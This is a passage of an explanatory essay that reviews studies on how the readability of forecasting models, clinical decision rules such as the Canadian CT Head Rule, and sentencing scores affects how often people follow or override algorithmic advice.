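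The most obvious difference is the data. The moving average left out promotions and holidays. Suppose Mother's Day is next week and the moving average recommends six handbags. An allocator who raises that to ten is adding a fact the model lacks, as the doctor did with the visiting daughter. If she makes the same change to the neural network's recommendation, she may be counting Mother's Day twice, because the recommendation already reflects it. So a sensible allocator would overrule the moving average more often than the neural network, even if both models were equally easy to read.

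The researchers respond that overruling the readable model reduced sales even where the two models performed similarly. This is good evidence that many of the overrides were mistakes, but not that readability caused them. The network's quantities may simply have been closer to what allocators already had in mind. Performance is also harder to judge here than with apartments, which have a known sale price. If an allocator sends five handbags instead of six and all five sell, nobody knows whether the sixth would have sold too.

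The company was also phasing out the moving average. Allocators had presumably seen it make plenty of mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who have seen a model err are less willing to use it. The network had a shorter track record. When a company replaces a model, its staff may also reasonably conclude that the company thinks the old one isn't very good.

Peer involvement may also have affected the result, because colleagues of the allocators worked on the network. Readability and peer involvement can combine in four ways, and the Tapestry comparison covers only two: a readable model without the peers' endorsement and an opaque model with it. The table uses invented acceptance rates to show why that is a problem.

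| What really raises acceptance | Readable, no peers | Readable, peers | Opaque, no peers | Opaque, peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity alone | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Peers alone | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Only the two together | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

In every row, a researcher who sees only the outer two columns finds 50% for the readable model and 70% for the opaque one. The rows differ only in the middle columns, for which the company had no model. DeStefano and colleagues favour the bottom row or something close to it, based on the interviews.

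The gaps wouldn't be especially hard to fill. The company could give every allocator the moving average's recommendations and show the formula to a random half of them, which is how the house-price experiments isolated readability. It could also have colleagues test the model, then tell a random half of each group that they had done so. That would fill all four columns with a single set of recommendations.

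Measuring the effect of the extra data would require a third model. An additive model could use the same 16 weeks of sales, promotions and holidays as the neural network, but show a separate effect for each. Comparing it with the moving average would show what happens when a readable model gets better data. Comparing it with the network would come closer to isolating the effect of readability, because both would use the same data and be equally unfamiliar to the staff, although their outputs would still differ for some handbags.

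Companies can run tests like these on real users. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, ran one at a French robo-advisor, an online service that recommends investments automatically. They randomly assigned clients to see either a recommended level of risk alone or the same kind of recommendation with graphs showing the basis for it. The graphs didn't produce the increase in adherence that earlier research had suggested. They explained a recommendation and didn't necessarily reveal the whole model, but the study avoids most of the confusion in the Tapestry comparison.

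### A bread shop with one algorithm

Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, ran an online experiment that is much closer to the missing comparison. Participants managed a bread shop and decided each day how many loaves to order before knowing how many customers would come. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy newspapers in the morning and can't return the unsold ones.

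The analysis covers 609 college graduates recruited on Mechanical Turk, who earned $4.90 on average, including a bonus that depended on their shop's profits. Some faced steady demand of 450 to 550 loaves a day, while others faced erratic demand of 50 to 950. Nobody told them these ranges. After three practice days and five days alone, most participants had 30 days with an algorithm's help. On each of those days, they entered their own order, saw the algorithm's, and chose between the two.

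A control group had no help, and every other group got recommendations from the same algorithm, which adjusted them according to past sales. One group saw the recommendations with only general information about AI. Others also saw the reasoning behind the algorithm's design, its step-by-step workings drawn as a decision tree, or both. Another group saw a running total of the algorithm's profits next to their own. The table shows how often people chose the algorithm's order.

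| What participants saw | Steady demand | Erratic demand |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Plus design reasoning | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| Plus decision tree | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Plus reasoning and tree | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Plus running profits | 41.2% | 54.8% |

Seeing how the algorithm worked seems to have made people less likely to follow it, while learning why it existed made no difference. Across both kinds of demand, people who saw the tree followed the algorithm 37.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for those who saw only the recommendation. (The paper prints 39.9%, but its subgroup figures average 37.9%, which also fits its reported p-value.) That difference is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.074). People who saw both the tree and the design reasoning followed the algorithm 35.7% of the time, which is significantly less than the recommendation-only group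 (p = 0.015).

Most people would have earned more by following the algorithm, and only 52 of the 609 participants outperformed it. Accepting its order every time would have raised profits by about 27% on average with erratic demand, but only 3% with steady demand. Anyone in the steady group who noticed that sales hovered around 500 could do nearly as well alone, so ignoring the algorithm cost that group fairly little profit.

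Altintas and colleagues blame "computational overconfidence". Judging from participants' comments, people who saw the tree could work out the recommendation themselves and then wrongly believed they could improve on it. This resembles overconfident troubleshooting, but the experiment had no peers, better data or outgoing model. Participants also had no knowledge of the bread trade, so they seem to have overrated their ability to do the calculation rather than their expertise.

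The lower figures may also include people who understood the tree and applied it before the algorithm's order appeared on the screen. If an allocator enters 520, sees 523, and keeps her own order, the experiment counts this as a rejection, although she has followed the model almost exactly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had the same problem in their pilot. The choice rates in the table can't separate people who copied the algorithm's method from people who dismissed it, but the distance between each final order and the recommendation would.

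It isn't clear that uncertainty changes the effect of readability. DeStefano and colleagues found the advantage of the opaque model under high perceived uncertainty, which might suggest that readable models do worst when outcomes are hard to predict. In the bread shop experiment, the tree alone lowered adherence by 10 points when demand was steady and by 4 when it was erratic. The tree with the design reasoning showed the opposite pattern, lowering adherence by 7 points when demand was steady and by 12 when it was erratic. Neither tree's effect differed significantly between steady and erratic demand.

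Uncertainty did make people follow the algorithm more overall, 48.3% of the time against 37.5%, but those with erratic demand trusted it less, at 3.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.8. They may have followed it because they trusted themselves even less. Their use of it also fell by about one percentage point per day. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged the algorithm by whether its order matched the day's sales. With demand this erratic, even the best possible order looks wrong on most days. An order of 600 loaves is far too large for a day with 90 customers, but it may still be the right order for the next day.

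Showing people the algorithm's profits next to their own addressed that problem. Participants who saw this display trusted the algorithm most, at 4.8 overall, and didn't follow it any less than people who saw only the recommendation. The researchers recruited this group four months after the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

### When seeing the workings meant fewer changes

Leif Feddersen's forecasting study, cited above, found something quite different. Feddersen recruited Mechanical Turk workers who had jobs in sales or management, or were studying for them. They reviewed 14-day sales forecasts based on real Walmart data for three food products, and could drag any figure up or down before signing off.

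The forecasts came from Prophet, an additive model that splits sales into a general level, a yearly pattern, a weekly pattern and the effects of special events. For one product on 30 May 2016, the level was 72 units. Prophet subtracted 28.4 because late May was a slow time of year, subtracted another 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 because it was Memorial Day, for a forecast of about 70 units.

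One group saw only the forecast. Another saw the forecast's parts and how they added up. The last group saw the parts and could also change each one, for instance by redrawing the yearly pattern.

| Version | People | Share of forecasts changed | Size of changes | Final error relative to Prophet's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 75 | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 |
| Parts visible | 77 | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 |
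| Parts visible and adjustable | 78 | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 |

A change size of 0.38 means that people moved the forecast figures by 38% as much as a perfect correction would have required. By this measure, people stayed significantly closer to Prophet when they could see its parts. All three groups made the forecasts slightly worse on average, and their errors did not differ significantly.

Their overrides did considerably improve the forecast for one product, where Prophet's was visibly too low. Large losses occurred only for products where Prophet was clearly better than a simpler forecasting method. People seem to have spotted an obviously bad forecast, but they also kept adjusting good ones.

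People with the adjustable version left the most forecasts unchanged, but some made enormous changes. Redrawing a yearly pattern can alter every day of the forecast at once. This group also said they understood the model less than the others did, although they had received the same explanation as the group that could view the model but not adjust it. The black-box group, which received no explanation, claimed to understand the model best, changed the most forecasts and was the most satisfied with the results. If any group was overconfident, it was this one, which is the opposite of the Tapestry account.

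Feddersen points out a serious weakness in the study, which is that the difference in adherence may partly reflect who chose each task. He posted the three versions as separate tasks at the same time, and experienced workers may have picked the black-box version because it had the fewest instructions to read and so paid best per hour. They would also have noticed that the bonus rewarded improvements on Prophet's forecast without penalising harm, which made it worth changing everything. The black-box group did report being more motivated by the bonus than the adjustable group did.

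If the result is real, the model's complexity might explain why it differs from the others. Feddersen cites *The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022) for the idea that people may stop trusting an algorithm if seeing how it works makes it look too simple. A three-week average is about as simple as a forecasting model can be, and an allocator who sees it may reasonably think she can do better. Prophet's yearly curve, weekday effects and holiday adjustments seem like more than most people could work out in their heads. The bread-shop algorithm would also count as simple, since the researchers chose it partly because it was easy to explain to novices. This explanation fits all three studies, but none of them varied only the model's complexity.

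### Experience and peers without a readable model

Experience and peers can also affect whether people follow an algorithm when its readability is not a factor. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, studied drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform whose algorithm recommended where to go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation when it clashed with their own past experience of that place at that time of day, or when other drivers were doing something else.

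A driver rejecting advice that clashes with experience looks a lot like an allocator overruling the moving average, but the study didn't compare a readable algorithm with a hidden one. People can evidently find fault with a model's advice without seeing its formula. For example, a driver who has sat outside the station at 3 p.m. before can question a recommendation to go there at that time.

Not all of this is overconfidence. The platform designed the algorithm to make the whole system more efficient, and Liu and colleagues note that such goals can conflict with those of the individual user. Sending twenty drivers to a quiet suburb may shorten waiting times there but be bad for most of those drivers. Following other drivers can also be sensible if they know where the passengers are. Tapestry's allocators had less reason to suspect a conflict, since they and the model were both supposed to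 send stock where it would sell.

The drivers' response to their peers makes social proof at Tapestry more believable, although the drivers could watch their peers ignore the algorithm, whereas the allocators knew that their peers had helped to make one. An experiment by Greiner and colleagues is closer to the Tapestry case. People estimated Airbnb prices with an algorithm's help, and followed its advice more when the researchers described it as incorporating human expertise, especially if they were on fixed pay. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which summarises the experiment, doesn't give the size of the effect. In the house-price experiments, by contrast, relabelling the model as a human expert made no detectable difference. Perhaps people care less about whether advice comes from a human than about whether somebody competent helped to make the algorithm,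 but the experiments differed in more than their wording, so comparing them can't establish this. Neither involved respected colleagues, who may well be more persuasive than an anonymous expert.

If overconfidence is the main problem, companies could deal with it without hiding the model. In a study described in the same introduction, Dargnies and colleagues told managers how well their own hiring decisions had turned out, and the share willing to delegate to an algorithm rose from 34% to 50%. Zara, another fashion company, tried something similar with managers who set clearance prices with a model's help. According to IESE, a business school, easier-to-interpret feedback on the revenue they had achieved led managers to follow the model more, with the largest increase among those who had overridden it most.

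Such feedback would need to distinguish good overrides from bad ones, because staff sometimes do know better. A car-parts chain, for example, made more profit when it let staff adjust the inputs to its forecasts. Telling people which facts a model already includes might also help. In demand-forecasting experiments that the introduction attributes to Balakrishnan and colleagues, people tended to give an algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they had important information that the algorithm lacked. Listing the algorithm's inputs made them better at telling the two situations apart. Tapestry could list its neural network's inputs without making the network readable, so that an allocator who saw that it already accounts for Mother's Day would have no reason to add four more handbags for it.

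## Doctors and judges using simple decision rules

Emergency doctors have worked for decades with rules short enough to print on a pocket card. Researchers derive such a rule from the records of thousands of patients, check it on thousands more and publish it, and each doctor then decides whether to follow it. These rules have much stronger evidence behind them than the crude forecast that Tapestry's allocators overruled, which their company was about to stop using. Doctors can read the rules and look up the evidence, which several of the hospitals described below had helped to collect.

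The Ottawa ankle rules, probably the best-known example, reserve X-rays for patients who have tenderness at certain points on the bone or can't take four steps. According to *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (1995), doctors of varying experience could apply the rules in many settings, and they ordered fewer X-rays without missing more fractures. But in a survey of doctors in several countries, fewer than a third of those in the United States, France and Spain said they used the rules. Fear of being sued and patients' expectation of an X-ray were important reasons.

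### Seven questions about a head injury

More than 90% of the CT scans that doctors order for minor head injuries show no clinically important brain injury, and every scan exposes the patient to radiation. The Canadian CT Head Rule is meant to pick out the patients who need one. It applies to people aged 16 or over who lost consciousness, lost some memory or became disoriented after a blow to the head, but who score at least 13 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of alertness. Written as questions, the version that Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2010), in *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule*, tested goes like this:

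1. Is the patient's score still below 15 two hours after the injury?
2. Does the doctor suspect an open or depressed skull fracture?
3. Is there any sign of a fracture at the base of the skull, such as bruising around both eyes or clear fluid leaking from the nose or ear?
4. Has the patient vomited at least twice?
5. Is the patient 65 or older?
6. Has the patient forgotten more than the last 30 minutes before the impact?
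7. Was the accident of a dangerous kind, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, a crash that threw the patient out of a vehicle, or a fall of more than three feet or five stairs?

The doctor orders a scan at the first yes. Seven noes mean no scan.

This is a decision tree with eight leaves, seven of which recommend a scan. It is a fast-and-frugal tree, which asks a few yes-or-no questions and can give its recommendation after any of them. For a 70-year-old who trips on a kerb, blacks out for a few seconds and then feels fine, the tree recommends a scan at question 5 and skips the last two questions. A 40-year-old with the same story gets through all seven questions and goes home without a scan.

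Katsikopoulos, Pereira and Keller (2026), in *Fast-and-frugal decision trees for clinicians*, argue that clinicians resist standard decision models partly because the models are opaque and involve overwhelming calculations, and that this resistance can be well justified. They propose short decision trees instead. If opacity were the main obstacle, clinicians should have accepted the head rule readily.

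### Same hospitals, opposite results

Stiell's group tested the head rule at twelve Canadian emergency departments. They paired hospitals with similar scanning rates and randomly chose one from each pair to promote the rule. Doctors at these six hospitals agreed to order scans according to the rule, attended a one-hour teaching session, and got pocket cards and posters. To order a scan, they had to fill in a form, either ticking the rule's criteria or giving a reason for overriding it. Doctors at the other six hospitals heard nothing about the study.

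Around the same time, the same departments took part in a trial of a second rule, which covers X-rays and other images of the neck (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009, *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*). Doctors first check for high-risk features, any of which means an X-ray. They then check for low-risk features, such as a simple rear-end collision or having walked since the accident, which make it safe to test how far the patient can turn their neck. A patient who has one of these and can turn their neck well enough needs no X-ray. *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* explains that researchers built the rule from 20 findings recorded for 8,924 patients, using recursive partitioning, the splitting procedure used to grow decision trees.

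The promotion was the same for both rules, down to the form. Each trial compared a year before it with a year during it.

| | Neck rule | Head rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging rate where promoted | 61.7% → 53.3% | 62.8% → 76.2% |
| Imaging rate at control hospitals | 52.8% → 58.9% | 67.5% → 74.1% |
| Rate thought achievable with the rule | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Forms completed | 85.7% | 78.0% |
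| Completed forms that applied the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |

The imaging rate fell at all six hospitals that promoted the neck rule and rose at all six that didn't, and the difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.001). In the year after the researchers removed the forms and other reminders, the rate stayed at about 53% at the hospitals that had promoted the rule and climbed to 61.7% at the others.

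Scans became more common at every hospital that promoted the head rule. The rise was twice as large as at the control hospitals, although that difference was not significant (p = 0.16).

Readability does not explain the contrast well. Doctors could read both rules in full, and they applied them correctly about equally often. If anything, the neck rule is harder, because some of its features are reasons for an X-ray and others are reasons against one, while every yes in the head rule supports the same decision.

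Part of the problem may have been that the hospitals promoting the head rule had little room to reduce scanning. They were already scanning 62.8% of patients before the trial began, and earlier research had suggested that doctors who followed the rule could scan as few as 62.4%. Seven of the twelve departments had helped to develop or validate the rule, so some of their doctors may already have been following it.

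Doctors can match the rule's scanning rate without following it closely, because the rate measures how many patients were scanned, not which ones. Suppose the rule recommends scans for 62 patients out of 100 and a doctor scans 62, but only 50 of them are patients the rule recommended scanning. The doctor has scanned 12 patients against the rule and left out 12 it recommended, so the doctor has departed from the rule for 24 patients even though the rates match exactly. Stiell and colleagues suggest that the later increase may partly have corrected this sort of variation, as doctors scanned patients they would previously have missed.

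It can't be the whole explanation, because the rate went well past 62.4%. Two hospitals also had odd figures. One that promoted the rule nearly doubled its patient numbers and ended up scanning 94.6% of them, and one control hospital's scanning rate rose from 22.4% to 60.4%. The rule looks no better with both left out. Scanning then rises from 61% to 71% where doctors were promoting the rule and from 73% to 76% where they weren't, according to a calculation from the published hospital figures.

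In a second randomised trial of the head rule, doctors also received regular feedback on their own scanning. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, a systematic review, reports that the share of patients scanned fell from 41.5% to 39.8%, compared with a change from 42.9% to 42.7% in the control group. The drop was not significant.

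### How many overrides?

The order forms show more directly how often doctors followed the rule. In the head trial, doctors completed 909 forms and ordered a scan despite a negative rule result in 141 cases (15.5%). In six cases, they did not order a scan despite a positive result.

Doctors may well override a rule almost entirely in the direction of caution, but these numbers can't show it. The form was part of the order for a scan, so a doctor who decided against scanning normally had no reason to fill one in. The data would therefore miss nearly all cases in which the rule recommended a scan and the doctor decided against it.

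The 15.5% also has the wrong denominator for judging how doctors treated the advice not to scan. It is a share of completed forms, most of which concerned patients whom the rule would have scanned anyway. The relevant group is the patients for whom the rule recommended no scan. Of the 1,531 patients at the promoting hospitals that year, 365 had no scan. Even if the rule was negative for every one of them, that makes at most 365 cases in which doctors followed a "no scan" recommendation, against at least 141 in which they didn't:

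141 / (141 + 365) = 28%

So doctors overrode at least 28% of the rule's recommendations not to scan. The scanning rate is further evidence of this. If the rule would have selected 62.4% of these patients for a scan, as in the earlier research, it would have spared the other 37.6%. Doctors scanned 76.2%, so at least 13.8% of all patients, or about 37% of those the rule would have spared, had a scan it didn't call for.

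Some of these apparent overrides were mistakes rather than decisions to disagree with the rule. Doctors misapplied the head rule on 17.5% of forms. One common mistake was to class an ordinary accident as a dangerous one, which changes the answer to question 7 from no to yes. A doctor who does that and orders a scan believes she is following the rule. The published figures don't make clear how many of the 141 were mistakes like this.

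In the neck trial the corresponding number was only 40 out of 1,672 forms, or 2.4%, but Stiell and colleagues counted only cases in which the doctor had read the rule as negative, so they would have missed any doctor who misread it as positive. The two figures may therefore measure different things, and they don't establish that doctors overrode the head rule six times as often. Stiell and colleagues also quote compliance of 86% to 95% with these rules in earlier trials, but the 86% is the share of neck forms that doctors completed, and a doctor can complete a form perfectly and still order an X-ray against the rule.

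The overrides had little medical benefit. The head rule was positive for all 88 patients with clinically important brain injuries whose forms were complete enough to score, so scanning people when the rule was negative didn't find any more. None of the 40 patients X-rayed against the neck rule had a neck injury. However, some doctors in the head trial thought that even trivial findings on a scan should be recorded, not just clinically important ones, which is a reason to scan patients with a negative result.

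### Why doctors scanned anyway

Curran, Brehaut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial*, invited 32 doctors and interviewed eight, from four of the hospitals that had promoted the head rule. The interviews appeared in print more than seven years after the trial ended, so the doctors were recalling old habits, and the eight who volunteered probably had a higher opinion of the rule than their colleagues did. Seven of the eight considered the evidence for it strong. Few of the doctors' reasons for departing from the rule were complaints about its logic.

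Memory came up in every interview. Some doctors said the rule was short enough to remember, while others could never recall one or two of the criteria, especially on a busy shift. This problem hardly arises in the house-price experiments, where a computer calculated and displayed the prediction. Doctors using a paper rule have to work out the result themselves. An opaque model that printed "no scan needed" would at least not require them to remember the criteria.

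Several doctors were unsure what counted as a dangerous accident. One was confused about falls from a height and thought some colleagues were too. Others mixed in criteria from other head-injury rules, which they considered much the same, so they were following a combined rule that nobody had tested.

Some doctors also openly disagreed with the rule. Half relied on their own judgement when they felt uncertain, and would scan a patient who met none of the criteria but worried them. One departed from the age criterion more than from any other, and another called it contentious. This is the same objection as the one to the age cutoff in the invented pneumonia tree, and the doctors could make it only because they could see that the cutoff was 65. But age was one of seven criteria, and nothing in the interviews suggests that disagreement about it explains the 13-point rise in scanning.

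The circumstances of the emergency department probably mattered more. CT scanners had become easy to access, and in most departments they were available around the clock. Five of the eight doctors said that a patient's emotional state could influence them, and some admitted to scanning very anxious patients who wanted a scan. They disagreed about whether scanning saved time. One thought each scan added an hour or two to a patient's stay, while another ordered scans to move patients out and free up beds. When Stiell and colleagues interviewed doctors after the trial, many also said they could bypass the rule without consequences.

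These pressures may explain why the neck rule did better. A patient with a possible neck injury often lies strapped to a board in a rigid collar until someone rules out a fracture. If a doctor can do that by asking her to turn her head, both of them wait less. For a head injury, not scanning may mean examining the patient thoroughly and monitoring them, so a scan can seem quicker. Stiell and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear, and nobody has tested this explanation.

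Liability, like convenience, gives doctors a reason to depart from a rule. *Smart strategies for doctors and doctors-in-training* (Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2009) describes "defensive" decision making, which arises where patients can sue doctors for doing too little but not for doing too much. A doctor in that position may fully believe a rule that advises against a scan and order the scan anyway. Making the rule easier to read won't help, because the doctor already accepts its reasoning.

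The doctors' accounts don't always match what they wrote down at the time. Doctors often mentioned anxious patients in the interviews, but doctors in the neck trial rarely recorded any reason for overriding the rule, and they noted that the patient had insisted in only two cases. The difference may be because the two trials concerned different injuries. Doctors looking back years later may also prefer to cite the patient's wishes than to say they were in a hurry.

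### Advice on a screen

American hospitals have two rules for children with head injuries, one for those under two and one for older children. Both come from PECARN, a research network for paediatric emergency care. Each rule is a short list of warning signs, and a child with none of them has a very low risk of a serious brain injury and shouldn't normally need a scan.

Between November 2011 and June 2014, eleven emergency departments built the rules into their electronic records. The computer applied the rules to what staff had entered, then displayed a recommendation and the child's estimated risk, so staff did not have to remember the rules. Two more departments served as controls, but the hospitals were not randomly assigned. The analysis included 16,635 children at the hospitals that built in the rules and 2,394 at the controls.

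The effect was small. Among very-low-risk children, scanning fell significantly at two of the four specialist children's departments with the tool, by 2.3% and 3.7% after adjustment for the trend over time. Scanning fell less at the other two, and those falls could have been due to chance. Scanning did not fall consistently at the general emergency departments, and it dropped from 7.1% to 2.6% at the control hospital of that type, which had no tool.

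The general departments had little room to improve. Before they had the tool, their doctors scanned only 2.1% to 4.0% of very-low-risk children, so they were already making the recommended decision for 96% to 98% of them. That agreement rate would look like excellent adherence if it were measured only after the tool arrived. Some of these doctors may have been following the published rules from memory, but others would not have scanned a cheerful child with a small bump anyway.

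Agreement was lower in another set of hospital records, where 38% of children aged two or over had a scan against the PECARN recommendation. Doctors departed from the rule more often for children with changed speech, lethargy, altered mood or an unsteady walk. A doctor who scans a child for an unsteady walk may be reacting to something the rule's short list handles badly, as the doctor in the pneumonia example did with the visiting daughter.

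None of these studies shows whether readability raised or lowered adherence. Testing that would require giving some doctors the same recommendations without showing how they were derived. The control hospitals don't provide this comparison, because their doctors received no recommendations. The PECARN software could have provided it by showing the warning signs behind its advice to only a random half of the doctors. Without such a comparison, the 28% override rate could be higher than it would have been with a black box, because doctors can dispute rules they can read, or it could be lower.

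Doctors' stated preferences don't settle the question either. Laan, Peute and Srivastava (2026), in *Exploring Healthcare Providers' Expectations and Perceptions of AI Machine Learning Decision Tree Models*, interviewed 15 Dutch health professionals and 8 policymakers. Some of the professionals wanted AI systems to explain their reasoning, while others thought this redundant. The study was about models "based on" decision trees, but its examples include XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees and is no easier to read than a neural network.

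### A chart, a talk and a three-question tree

Research on chest pain comes closer to comparing a decision tree with something less readable. In the 1980s, doctors at a 100-bed rural hospital in Michigan sent about 90% of patients with suspected acute heart disease to the coronary care unit rather than to an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. Only 25% of those sent to the unit had had a heart attack.

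In *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) tried to improve doctors' admission decisions with the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument. This logistic regression formula uses seven findings from the patient's history and electrocardiogram (ECG) to calculate the probability of acute heart disease. The researchers printed a chart of 54 probabilities on a pocket card so that doctors didn't have to do the arithmetic. For a patient whose main complaint is chest pain, with no earlier heart attack, no history of taking nitroglycerin for chest pain and none of the listed ECG changes, the chart gives 19%. If the same patient has the most serious combination of ECG changes, the probability is 78%.

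For a year from July 1988, the trainee doctors had the cards every other week. The cards had no detectable effect on where they sent patients (odds ratio 1.046, where 1 means no effect). The trial included only 89 patients, so it could have missed a modest effect.

But use of the coronary care unit had already fallen steeply before anyone received a card. Green had described the instrument at a departmental conference in November 1987. In the six months before the trial, the odds of a patient going to the unit were about a sixth of what they had been in the mid-1980s (odds ratio 0.165), which would mean a drop from 90% of patients to roughly 60%. The trainees were now distinguishing patients with heart attacks from those without as well as the instrument could at its best, whether or not they had the card with them.

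Nobody had memorised the 54 probabilities, but Green and Mehr suspect that the doctors had learned which findings to look for. This would be an influence of the model on their decisions, but an experiment that shows the model one week and hides it the next can't detect it, because doctors still remember the important findings when the model is hidden. Participants in the house-price pilot learned the formula's weights in much the same way. The easier a model is to learn, the more its influence will be understated by comparing decisions made when it is shown with those made when it is hidden.

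The fall may have other causes. The records have a gap of more than two years, from September 1985 to early 1988, and practice may have changed in that time. A single conference talk rarely changes what doctors do for long, and the department had also begun to question its use of the unit at regular case reviews. *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units* (Hagen, 1997), an editorial published with the study, gives this informal feedback much of the credit.

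The finding led Green and Mehr to build a fast-and-frugal tree for the same decision:

1. Does the ECG show a particular change in what is called the ST segment? If yes, send the patient to the coronary care unit. If no, go to question 2.
2. Is chest pain the patient's main complaint? If no, send the patient to an ordinary bed. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Does the patient have any one of the remaining warning signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If yes, coronary care unit. If no, ordinary bed.

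Wegwarth and colleagues report that this tree sent more of the patients who had heart attacks to the unit than either the instrument or doctors' unaided judgement did, with comparatively few false alarms. They also say that many doctors disliked the instrument because it was complex and opaque. Gigerenzer is a leading advocate of simple rules, so the favourable result is unsurprising, but it does fit Rudin's argument that a readable model needn't be less accurate.

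However, this comparison measures accuracy rather than adherence. Applying a tree to patients' records shows how good its decisions would have been if doctors had always followed it, but not how often they would have followed it. The chart is also partly transparent. The card lists all 54 outcomes, and a doctor can see how the probability changes when one finding changes, but not why the answer is 42% rather than 35%. The tree is easier to remember, which may be a bigger advantage in an emergency department than being easier to inspect.

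Two other chest-pain studies suggest that the way a hospital introduces a rule can matter a good deal. Hagen describes the Goldman protocol, which its developers also built by recursive partitioning, from nine clinical and two ECG findings. In a trial with 1,921 patients at an urban teaching hospital, staff gave doctors its risk estimates and recommendations on flowsheets and stickers, with nobody there to discuss them. Doctors admitted 52% of patients in the weeks with the advice and 51% in the weeks without it.

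Another hospital made a rule its standard of care after three months of pilot testing and training. The rule sorted patients into four levels of risk using the ECG and three other signs. *Decision rule improves cardiac triage* reports that doctors sent 36% of patients without major complications to an observation unit or an unmonitored ward, up from 21% before the change. The improvement came entirely from patients at very low risk. Safety didn't appear to suffer, since 33 of the 35 patients who did have major complications were in closely monitored beds, compared with 8 of 9 beforehand. This was a before-and-after comparison with a different rule, so it doesn't prove that local policy made the difference. But a doctor who sends a patient with chest pain to an unmonitored ward is in a much safer position if she is following hospital policy.

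### Judges and points scores

Most readable models used in courts are points scores. In Virginia, a worksheet for certain nonviolent crimes adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, sex and criminal record. If the total is low enough, the worksheet recommends an alternative to prison or jail. The judge can see how the points add up and can impose a different sentence.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened after the state introduced the worksheet. Judges began giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter sentences to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

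Judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend and the worksheet adds points for youth. This would be an error if sentences aimed only to prevent crime, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Since the score measures risk and judges also weigh blame, a more accurate score would not stop them from overriding it for this reason.

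As with the pneumonia tree, judges might follow the score less because they can read it. A judge who sees that a young man is over the cutoff only because of the points for his age knows which points to discount. It is a guess that judges reason this way, since Virginia gave none of them an opaque score for comparison.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised study in Dane County, Wisconsin, of decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. The Public Safety Assessment, a points score with a published formula, uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and history to predict whether they will miss court or commit a new crime. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the score. Seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants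 did afterwards. It may have led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it classed as risky, but the researchers treat this evidence as only suggestive.

A result could be close to zero even if the judge didn't reject the score. The file includes the defendant's age, charges and record anyway, and a judge who gives them roughly the same weight as the formula does will usually reach the same decision without it. The judge could also have learned which facts the formula weights most from the cases that showed the score, and applied this to the others, as the trainee doctors in Michigan seem to have done with the chart.

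## Recommendations with and without an explanation

The hospital and court studies did not compare the same advice with and without the reasons for it. Other researchers have made that comparison, mostly using opaque models with after-the-fact explanations. The relevance of their results to decision trees therefore depends on what the explanations contained.

### Intensive-care doctors in Vienna

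Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, gave 32 doctors at the Medical University of Vienna four hours to work through the records of 59 real, critically ill patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, and then gave a final one. The computer's estimate was a predetermined number, but the doctors believed it came from one of two systems that used the latest machine learning. Both systems displayed the same number, and the only difference was that one also displayed a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced it most.

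The median weight of advice was 0.33, so doctors typically moved a third of the way towards the computer's estimate. The median was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.115).

However, the doctor didn't change their decision at all in 30% of cases, and the median for the remaining cases was about 0.5.

The chart was a mock-up that mixed real and fictional factors and gave them random values, so it showed neither the model's own logic nor a genuine after-the-fact explanation. Some doctors rightly questioned the factors afterwards. The experiment suggests that doctors don't follow advice more just because it comes with an official-looking chart, but it didn't test how they respond to sound reasons. The researchers chose the number of doctors to detect a difference of 0.2 in the weight of advice, so they may have missed a smaller one.

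### Explanations in the form of rules

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations that looked more like a readable model. The experiment had 300 participants from Mechanical Turk. Half predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and half predicted whether people had high or low incomes. Within each half, a third worked alone, a third saw an opaque model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short if-then rule.

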